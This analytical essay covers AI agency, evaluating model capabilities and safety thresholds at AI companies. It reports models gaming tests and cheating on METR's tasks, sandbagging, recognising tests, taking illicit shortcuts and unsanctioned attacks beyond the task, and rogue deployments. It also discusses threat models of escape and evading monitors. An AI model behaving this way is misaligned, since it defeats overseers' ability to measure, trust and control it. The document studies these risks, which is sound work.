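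A text predictor, trained only to assign probabilities to the next word of existing documents, is the hardest of the three. As with AlphaGo, a goal such as "predict the next word accurately" is much shorter than a list of the predictor's internal numbers. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and an observer who knows them and the goal can work out good moves. Working out good predictions also requires detailed knowledge of language and the world, and including that knowledge in the description removes much of the saving in length. Describing the predictor as an agent is likely to work better when a prompt makes it imitate someone with a plan, such as a chess player, though the goal is then the character's and will change with a new prompt.

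Whether a predictor counts as an agent under Kenton's test depends on which effect of its outputs we consider. If developers rewarded inaccurate predictions instead of accurate ones, training would produce a different predictor, so the predictor and its training together behave like an agent with respect to its score. If someone instead connected a sprinkler to the finished predictor, so that the word "rain" turned it on, training on the same old documents would still have produced the same predictor, so the test doesn't count it as an agent with respect to the sprinkler. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result for their measure, which is always zero for a goal that a system can't affect. Their measure can be high for a predictor's accuracy, but must be zero for changing how an existing document ends.

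### Selection and control

The route planner chooses a route and the driver follows it, which matches the distinction in Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on each and picks one. A control process steers a single course of events and can't go back to try another. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight.

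Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, in bits, is easier to calculate for selection than for control. If a planner compares 1,024 routes and picks the fastest, an observer can count the candidates and calculate a score of 10 bits. A guided missile follows only one path, so the observer has to imagine where it might have gone without guidance, and different assumptions give different scores. Much of the difficulty with baselines comes from applying a measure suited to selection to control systems.

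Many systems both select and control. A chess program searches through possible moves to steer one game. Its selection is judged by how highly its own evaluation rates the moves it picks, and its control by its results. These measures can differ widely. A route planner with an outdated map may find the best of 1,024 routes on the map and send the driver to a bridge that closed last year. It still scores 10 bits for selection, though it may have made her journey longer.

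A thermostat controls without searching, and so does a plant, which Demski thinks of as a very complex thermostat. He was responding to an essay that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally for options that score highly on an explicit objective, which he thought left out some powerful systems. He doesn't claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. Someone choosing among slot machines can try each as often as she likes, which resembles selection, but he calls it control because every pull wins or loses real money. By the end of his response, he suspects that the two terms describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

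### Who optimizes when someone runs the plan?

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes an imaginary text predictor that is very good at selection but controls nothing. It has no wants, no memory between uses and no training in pursuing long-term plans. When its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the predictor for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

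The owner doesn't run it, and the model does nothing to persuade him. Veedrac describes what might have happened if he had. The program might have crashed, or placed a large number of orders. In the worst case, some of the new programs would have detected that they were poorly coordinated, improved one another and grown into a powerful system devoted to paperclips. No one trained the model to pursue this outcome. Veedrac explains that a program which keeps pursuing a goal is a good answer to the question, and the model had learned to give good answers.

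The first part of the story is more convincing than the last. A predictor that has learned what helpful answers look like could well write a program that calls a model. But for that program to grow into a dangerous system, a long chain of hastily written code would have to keep working, and the essay describes this happening without showing that it is likely. One critic objected that agency and the power to optimize are not independent under any reasonable definition. The story partly supports this objection. Veedrac concedes that to write the program, the model had to form some idea of what running it would achieve, so it was already reasoning about effects, even if it did not aim to bring them about. And the model has no effect on the supply of paperclips until the program starts its loop of asking and acting.

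Suppose the owner could get 100 paperclips by himself and gets 1,000 by running the program. The model's contribution is 900, because he would have that many fewer without it. The owner's contribution is 1,000, because without him nobody would run the program and there would be no paperclips. The two contributions add up to 1,900, although there are only 1,000 paperclips. Averaging each contribution over the two orders in which the parts might be added gives the model (0 + 900)/2 = 450 and the owner (100 + 1,000)/2 = 550, but this is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show which of them was optimizing.

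Kenton's test is more informative here. Suppose the main supplier runs out of paperclips while the owner is asleep. The program asks the model for another idea and tries a different supplier. Neither the sleeping owner nor the model, if nobody queried it, would have responded to the change. The program and model adapt when they run together, although neither would do so alone. In Demski's terms, the model did the selecting and the running arrangement does the controlling. Flint, who thinks it is a mistake to look for the one part of a system that optimizes, would presumably end the analysis there.

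Someone who wants to prevent the outcome still has to look at the parts, because each offers a different place to intervene. The owner can refuse to run the program, and a developer can train the model not to write such programs. If the owner replaces himself with software that runs whatever the model writes, the model's answers stay the same, but no one decides which of them to carry out.

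## Can capacity be inferred from performance?

An evaluator who sees a system take 1 point instead of waiting for 10 usually knows only what it did, not what it could have done. Success is better evidence of capacity than failure is of its absence. A chess program that beats a strong opponent a hundred times can almost certainly play well, unless someone gave it the moves or the scorer made a mistake. A program that loses a hundred times may be weak, but it may also have misread its instructions, had too little time for each move, or pursued some goal other than winning.

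An evaluator can often rule out misleading explanations of success. Someone who guesses at ten questions with four options each will get them all right about once in a million attempts, so luck soon becomes implausible. Using new questions rules out success from leaked answers. Repeating a failed test helps much less in explaining the failure, because a program that misreads its instructions is likely to misread them every time.

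A rough calculation shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to be able to do a task. If it is able, her prompt has a 40 per cent chance of getting it to succeed. If it isn't, there is still a 2 per cent chance of a false success. Then:

P(able | success) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.02) ≈ 0.95

P(able | failure) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.98) ≈ 0.38

A success raises her estimate from 50 to 95 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 38. If the prompt had a 95 per cent chance of bringing out the ability, a failure would lower her estimate to about 5 per cent. A failure is therefore stronger evidence that the ability is missing when the test is more likely to bring it out. Psychologists have studied this problem in animals and people for nearly a century.

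### Rats without a reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik reported on three groups of hungry rats that ran through a maze once a day. Doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing far ahead. One group found food at the end every time and another never did. The third found none for ten days, and then found food from the eleventh day on. UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching page with redrawn graphs of the results, gives approximate numbers of wrong turns:

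| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every trial | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from trial 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the third group first found food at the end of trial 11, so it could not affect their behaviour until trial 12, when they made about as few mistakes as the rats that had found food from the start. They are unlikely to have learned so much from a single rewarded run, because the rats fed from the first day had needed about six trials to cut their wrong turns from 30 to 16. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along. He called this latent learning, meaning learning that an animal doesn't show until it has a reason to. He also thought that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. The sudden improvement is good evidence that they had learned something useful, but weaker evidence that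 they had formed a map.

If a rat that knows nothing makes 30 wrong turns, and 5 is the best the third group could do, then by Everitt and colleagues' ratio these rats used (30 − 16)/(30 − 5), or 0.56, of their potential advantage on trial 11. Nobody could have calculated this on trial 11, because the rats did not reach 5 until a day later.

The rats that never found food kept making about 16 wrong turns. They had probably learned the maze too, since their experience was the same as the third group's until that group found food. But the evidence for this comes from other rats, and an experimenter who tested only these rats would have seen no sign of it.

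### What people can do and what they will do

Employers have a similar difficulty with job applicants, who usually try hard on a selection test but may not work as hard once hired. In 1988, the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared how fast supermarket cashiers worked on ordinary days with how fast they worked when tested. The two speeds were only weakly correlated, so the fastest cashiers on the test were often not the fastest on ordinary days. A cashier who can scan 30 items a minute might usually scan 18, while one who can scan only 24 might usually scan 22.

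Sackett and his colleagues distinguished maximum performance from typical performance. A test measures something close to the maximum if people know they are being assessed, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to concentrate only for a short time. Everyone should then be trying hard, so most of the differences between people should come from ability. In ordinary work, the results also depend on how hard people choose to try and for how long.

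Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation on 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two computer retailers' websites. They wanted a task that was easy to learn but tiresome. The students had to click back and forth through the catalogues and distinguish products whose names differed by a single letter. Eight other volunteers gave up, saying the work was too strenuous or too boring. Under maximum conditions, the students worked harder, and their knowledge and skill predicted their results better. Their effort predicted their results less well, as one would expect if they were now all working fairly hard.

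Tests of this kind still don't remove every difference in motivation. Klehe and Anderson cite a study by Kirk and Brown in which people's confidence and need for achievement were related to their results on a test of maximum performance. Klehe and Anderson don't find the relation to confidence surprising, because confidence depends partly on knowing how able one is. They also treat typical and maximum performance as two ends of a scale, so one test can only be nearer the maximum than another.

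A short test can also overstate what someone can do over a longer period. A cashier who scans 30 items a minute for five minutes may be physically unable to keep up that pace for a whole shift. Estimates of what a model could do on a long task may be too high for the same reason if they are based on its results on short subtasks.

### Paying people to do well on IQ tests

For some years, the best-known evidence that low test scores can underestimate ability came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011). The paper combined experiments on 46 samples, totaling 2,008 people, that compared IQ scores with and without a reward for doing well. Rewards appeared to raise scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average scores and 0.26 in the others. Duckworth and colleagues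 concluded that a high score requires both intelligence and motivation, so a low score may come from a lack of either.

The journal has since retracted the paper at the researchers' request. Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, explains that almost a quarter of the paper's data came from a study that another journal retracted for fraud in January 2025. Without that study, the estimated gain falls to 7.1 points. Adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find large effects to be published more often, lowers it further to 2.4 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Warne is chief scientist at a company that offers an online IQ test, so he has an interest in showing that motivation matters little, but these estimates come from the retraction notice by Duckworth and her colleagues.

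Newer experiments also point to a small effect. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac offered adults money for better scores and found an average gain of about 2.5 points. The gain was not statistically significant in any of their three experiments, and larger payments did not produce larger gains. In a later experiment reported by PsyPost (2026), Bates offered half the participants a bonus for improving on a spatial reasoning test. Those offered the bonus said they would work harder, but they did no better than the others. He then ran another experiment with more than 1,200 adults and a different effort questionnaire, in case the wording of the first questionnaire had affected the result.

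Bates also found a reason to distrust what people say after a test about how hard they tried. Among 393 adults who took a short reasoning test, those who scored higher were more likely to say later that they had tried hard (a correlation of 0.24). But how hard people said beforehand they would try had almost no correlation with their scores (0.03). Some participants probably inferred how hard they had tried from how well they thought they had done. The retracted paper may have had the same problem. In its second study, observers watched videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test, and the boys who seemed more motivated scored higher. Boys who found the questions easy may have looked keener as a result.

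The people in these experiments were already making some effort, so the results don't show that effort is irrelevant. Warne acknowledges that a bored person who answers at random will do very badly. But extra money seems to add little once someone is trying, so a low score from an adult who has clearly tried is fairly good evidence of low ability on that test. The rats' results on trial 11 were much weaker evidence of what they knew, because they had no reason to hurry to the end of an empty maze.

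### Bringing out what a model can do

Evaluators can't usually motivate a language model with food or money, so they rely on elicitation, which means anything they do to get a model to show its abilities, including rewording the prompt, providing tools and giving it further training. Each of these can change the score a great deal. A clearer prompt may make clear which task the model is meant to attempt, and a tool that runs code lets it check its work. Allowing more attempts can also raise the score, without any change to the model. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on each independent try, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Ten tries would therefore raise its score from 20 to about 89 per cent, provided that software can recognise a correct solution.

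A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model scores 60 per cent with one prompt and 75 with another, and luck doesn't explain the difference, it was capable of more than 60 per cent all along. A third prompt might show that 75 was also too low. The bound applies only under the conditions of the test, since a model that multiplies correctly with a calculator may not be able to do so without one.

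Performance on a test is also a bound on a particular ability, which may not be the one the evaluator cares about. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man can spot forged Ming vases by showing him vases from the Yuan dynasty. Doing well would be evidence that he can spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A test should also resemble the conditions in which people will use the ability. For example, if a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a good test will contain a high proportion of those reviews. Harding and Sharadin recommend checking that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability and differs enough from tests of other abilities.

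When a model fails, an evaluator may want to know whether the ability is latent or absent. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Steering changes the numbers a network computes as it runs, without changing what it has stored from training.

Their method starts with two versions of one model, only one of which reliably shows some ability, such as solving mathematical problems. They give both versions the same questions, record the numbers each computes internally, and combine the differences into a single direction for each layer of the network. They then translate these directions into corresponding ones for a second model and shift its internal numbers along them while it answers, without training it further.

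In one experiment, the researchers took the direction for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B and applied it to a smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's score on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent. A version that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 18.2 per cent, even when prompted to reason step by step. Another experiment used a direction from a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a different set of mathematical questions from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent after the developers' own further training.

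One direction per layer, taken from a smaller model, is unlikely to have taught the larger model much mathematics. Most of the ability was probably there already, as Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude. They also found that the method's success depended on what the second model had learned in its original training. However, the gains took some tuning, as they chose settings, such as how strongly to apply the directions, by trying combinations on a separate set of questions.

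Their distinction depends on the methods available at the time. If no known prompt or steering method works, a latent ability looks the same as an absent one, and an evaluator may turn to training. But training can also teach a new skill, so improvement alone doesn't show that the ability was latent. Tolman's experiment suggests comparing how fast the model improves with how fast a beginner learns. Suppose 100 examples raise a model's score from 10 to 60 per cent, but raise the score of a similar model that surely lacks the skill only from 10 to 15. Most of the first model's gain is then hard to explain as new learning.

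A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case its failures are even weaker evidence of inability.

### One model and three time horizons

Even a success can be hard to credit when a model uses a method the evaluator has forbidden. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

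METR counts a run as cheating if the model gets a better result by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated horizon depends heavily on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
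|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (3/6) if the cheating runs are excluded and 70 per cent (7/10) if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon by the first method, at it by the second and within it by the third. The tasks in METR's set take people a day at most, so the two higher estimates also depend on projecting well past the longest task.

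A run in which the model cheats shows that it could get the scorer to accept its answer, but not whether it could have solved the task properly. The model used its ability on a different target from the one METR intended. Cheating runs are successes if the target is getting a pass from the scorer, but they are closer to missing data if the target is solving the task within the rules, because the model made no proper attempt.

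In the example, if the model had attempted all ten tasks properly, it would have solved between three and seven of them, assuming that its other six results stayed the same. By the same reasoning, 11.3 and 270 hours roughly mark the ends of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol, before allowing for chance. Cheating that METR failed to detect would lower the bottom of the range. The middle estimate, 71 hours, discards the runs in which the model cheated, which makes sense if it was as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. If it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve, the discarded runs would mostly have been failures, and 71 hours is too high. METR adds that discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five working years.

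METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate of cheating. Different instructions might therefore have produced a different horizon from the same model. The choice of method also affects how models rank. Transformer notes that by METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but it concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this upper limit on evidence from outside the test: the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review was meant to protect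 confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### Setting an upper limit

METR had used a similar argument for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors because it found no important changes in the model's affordances, its architecture (the design of the network) or the incentives in its training. As with the rats that never found food, part of the evidence about this model came from similar ones.

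Such arguments are reasonable when a new model closely resembles models that many people have used and tested. They are weaker if the new model was trained differently or has better tools. They can also repeat old mistakes, because trends are based on earlier test results. If evaluators failed to bring out the same ability in every earlier model, the trend will not show that the next one may have it.

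Repeated failures can also lower the limit if the attempts differ enough from one another. If the evaluator with the 40 per cent prompt tries five prompts that each have an independent 40 per cent chance of bringing out the ability, and all five fail, the probability that the model is able falls to about 8 per cent. If all five prompts have the same flaw, it stays close to 38 per cent. An evaluator rarely knows whether her prompts share a flaw. She can partly check by trying them on a model that she knows has the ability but doesn't normally show it. If they fail there too, their failure on the new model is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

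A few limits hold whatever anyone tries. No model can reliably predict tosses of a fair coin, or quote a private letter it has never seen and cannot find. But these limits come from missing information. Evaluators mostly want to know about skills such as programming, for which nobody can prove a useful maximum.

An evaluator can defend the more limited claim that a skilled team, with certain tools, a certain amount of training data and three months, could not get the model to do a task. This is good evidence that a less skilled team with the same resources would also fail, but it may not hold after someone invents a better method. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 67.8 per cent with its developers' own training, and anyone who had taken that as the most it could achieve would have been wrong by at least 3.5 percentage points.

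## Capability as a proxy for danger

AI companies' safety rules depend on knowing the upper limits of what their models can do. Several companies use capability as a proxy for danger by promising extra precautions once a model passes a capability threshold, a set level of skill at something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computers. A company can apply a threshold before anyone has used the model for harm, and even to a model that would never attempt harm by itself.

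### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, distinguishes High from Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems, using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do, not how often it would try, and in the second somebody else supplies the goal.

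On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the questions had leaked into the training data, so it wrote 20 new ones about recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. The benchmark results reflect the access OpenAI gives to approved security workers, not the default settings.

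OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical, because the company judged its safeguards good enough. At first, it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. OpenAI named two routes to serious harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. To address both, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions, and it uses monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these monitors may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI sets the threshold by capability alone, but the precautions it triggers also deal with how people use the model and how the model behaves.

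Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, assesses the model's capabilities and its misalignment separately. It places the model at level CB-1, which concerns help with making known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns new ones. On AI research, Anthropic says the model is far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend, and Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low.

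These ratings can move independently. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had rated Claude Fable 5's alignment risk "very low". By September the overall rating was "low", one step worse, although Anthropic still judged that its strongest models fell short of CB-2. The comparison is loose because the earlier rating covered only Claude Fable 5, while the September rating covered Anthropic's models as a group.

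Anthropic's policy used to give misalignment less attention. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explained that the policy had so far come into force mainly to address human misuse. The policy also contained commitments about harm that starts with the model's own behaviour, but the report's LessWrong version makes clear that these would apply only to future models that passed a capability threshold, so even the rules about a model's tendencies depended first on its capabilities. A later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, considered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, not deliberate human misuse. According to *Section 2*, a web summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has passed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of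 risk.

### Why companies start with capability

A system that can't do something harmful won't do it, whatever it tends to attempt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relies on this. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. The second conclusion doesn't depend on what the agents were inclined to do. METR expected this limit to loosen substantially within months.

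A model with no harmful tendency of its own can still do harm, because a user can supply the intention. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour and is much less likely than recent models to exceed the bounds people set for it. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

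Tendencies are also easier to change than abilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues greatly changed how risk-averse most models were just by rewording the prompt, and Harding and Sharadin argue that training against harmful tasks mostly affects whether a model tries them. Companies make such changes themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic also tested how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign by using a version with reduced safety training, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Someone who stole a model, or downloaded a publicly released one, could retrain it in much the same way, and earlier estimates of its behaviour would then be out of date.

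Another argument is that rare behaviour is hard to rule out. A model that attempts something forbidden in 3 per cent of the situations that matter has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent tests without an attempt. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tests with no attempts. Even that many would not help if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish.

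Upper limits on capability are uncertain too, but a cautious company can act before it has established one. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, when it had not confirmed the Critical level but could not rule it out. It had earlier said it would plan as though each new model might reach High. Waiting for proof would have avoided unnecessary controls if Astra had turned out to be weaker, but Astra did not, so waiting would have been much more dangerous.

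### A thousand opportunities

The effect of leaving out tendencies is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose two systems each meet 1,000 opportunities to do some harmful thing. If the chances are the same every time, then:

Expected harms = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance of success if attempted

The strong system succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts but attempts the act only once in 1,000 opportunities. Over 1,000 opportunities, it can be expected to cause 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.9 harms. The weak system succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts but attempts the act in a fifth of opportunities, so it can be expected to cause 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60 harms. A ranking by capability puts the strong system first, although the weak system's expected harm is about 67 times as great.

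Now suppose a malicious user controls some of the opportunities and can always get either system to make an attempt. The other opportunities go as before.

| Opportunities the malicious user controls | Expected harms, strong system | Expected harms, weak system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 60 |
| 50 | 45.9 | 72 |
| 90 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| 200 | 180.7 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 300 |

The order reverses when the user controls about 90 of the 1,000 opportunities. Above that point the capability ranking is right, and when he controls all 1,000, the ratio of harms equals the ratio of the two success rates. Whether capability is a good proxy for danger therefore depends on who gets to use the system, which isn't a property of the system itself.

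Refusals change the result again. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the strong system refused malicious requests at Astra's rate and the weak one never refused, the last row would be 76.5 for the strong system and 300 for the weak one, so the weak system would again be more dangerous. But if a determined user tried ten times, and each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusal, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, and the strong system's figure would rise to about 530. Real tries are not independent, since the same training defeats many of them and a user learns from those that fail, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

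The sum also treats all harms as equally bad, which understates the case for the proxy, because the most capable systems may do kinds of damage that weaker ones cannot do however often they try. Even with no malicious user, the strong system would do more total damage than the weak one if each of its successes did more than about 67 times as much. Averages also hide how harms are distributed. If the 1,000 opportunities fall to copies of one model that influence one another, an attempt rate of 0.001 might mean one attempt in almost every batch of 1,000. It might also mean no attempts in 999 batches out of 1,000 and an attempt by every copy in the other, with about 900 successes. Both patterns average 0.9 harms per batch, but they require different preparations.

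### Where the proxy misleads

Treating high capability as a reason for precautions is much safer than treating lower capability as a reason for reassurance. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks from it remained low, given the safeguards in place. In *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critic on LessWrong objects that Anthropic gave this conclusion as its reason for not writing a new risk report, so Opus 4.8 inherited the older model's risk profile. The weak system in the sum would have passed the same test. Anthropic also assessed Opus 4.8's alignment, though the critic doubts that its measures capture what they are supposed to. He argues that the reassurance goes further than the evidence in places, not that the model was unsafe.

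Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Together, these claims make it reasonable for the model to inherit a low risk rating, provided that separate evidence supports the claim about alignment.

The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks it was fair for Anthropic to skip the new risk report, but he warns that a company might hold back its strongest model as too dangerous and then cite that model's existence to justify fewer precautions for the next one. He doesn't think Anthropic did so here. He is more critical of a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which previously covered models that could significantly help people make such weapons and now covers only models that can stand in for scarce, world-class experts. Zvi argues that a lack of such experts is only one of many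 barriers to an attack. If he is right, a model could add to the danger by slightly lowering several other barriers and still fall below the threshold.

Danger also depends on how many agents are running and what they can access. Suppose a company runs a modest model as 10,000 agents, each with ten opportunities to cause harm. If the agents make an attempt at 1 per cent of opportunities and succeed in 2 per cent of attempts, the expected number of harms is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20, far above the strong system's 0.9. If the company then disconnects the agents from every system they could damage, the expected number falls to zero, even though the agents are as skilled as before.

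More capable models may even attempt fewer illicit shortcuts, because a model that can solve a task properly has less need for them. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation, in a simulation where they could take illicit shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcuts in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks properly. But OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra to respect limits, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

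Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold marks when a company should begin taking precautions and need not be read as a ranking of dangers. This is a good answer for models above the threshold. It is a weaker one for models below it, because a company may feel entitled to ask few questions about their behaviour, numbers or access.

### Separating the factors

Proposals to assess capability and inclination separately are older than the present thresholds. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and co-authors distinguished evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do it. They argued that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Evidence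 about the model's inclinations then helps determine whether the developer can release it safely.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Lee Sharkey and co-authors, 2024) further divides capabilities according to a system's affordances, the tools and opportunities available to it. Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever the system could come to do by using its current affordances to gain more. Suppose a model could run a company's accounts but can only exchange messages with one employee. Running the accounts is an absolute capability, and writing a persuasive message is a contextual one. If such a message could get the employee to hand over the accounts, running them is also a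 reachable capability.

This helps with the clever AI confined to a disk, which has large absolute capabilities and almost no contextual ones. If it has no contact with anyone, it can gain almost no further capabilities. If it can talk to a technician, how much it can gain depends partly on its own skill. Affordances are therefore not fully independent of capability, because a more capable system may be better at obtaining them. An inspector who checked only what the system could do today would miss this, while one who assumed it had every possible tool would miss the difference between a system in a locked room and one on an open network.

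The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also uses three factors. It lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances among the sources of systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. Romero and colleagues prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. It also covers harm that involves no rebellion or hidden aim. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age. It could produce the best allocation, and does when gender and age are not involved, so a test of its ability would not reveal the problem.

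METR's scheme is close to the European one but uses terms from criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed given the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument from similar parts. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining risk. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, points out that Anthropic has formalised this argument more fully than its cases on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons.

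Splitting the argument up helps if the parts can fail separately. Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of having the means, a 0.1 chance of having the motive, and a 0.1 chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to do serious damage may also be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors. If having the means raised the other two chances to 0.5 each, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

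### The tests and incidents of 2026

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and outputs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

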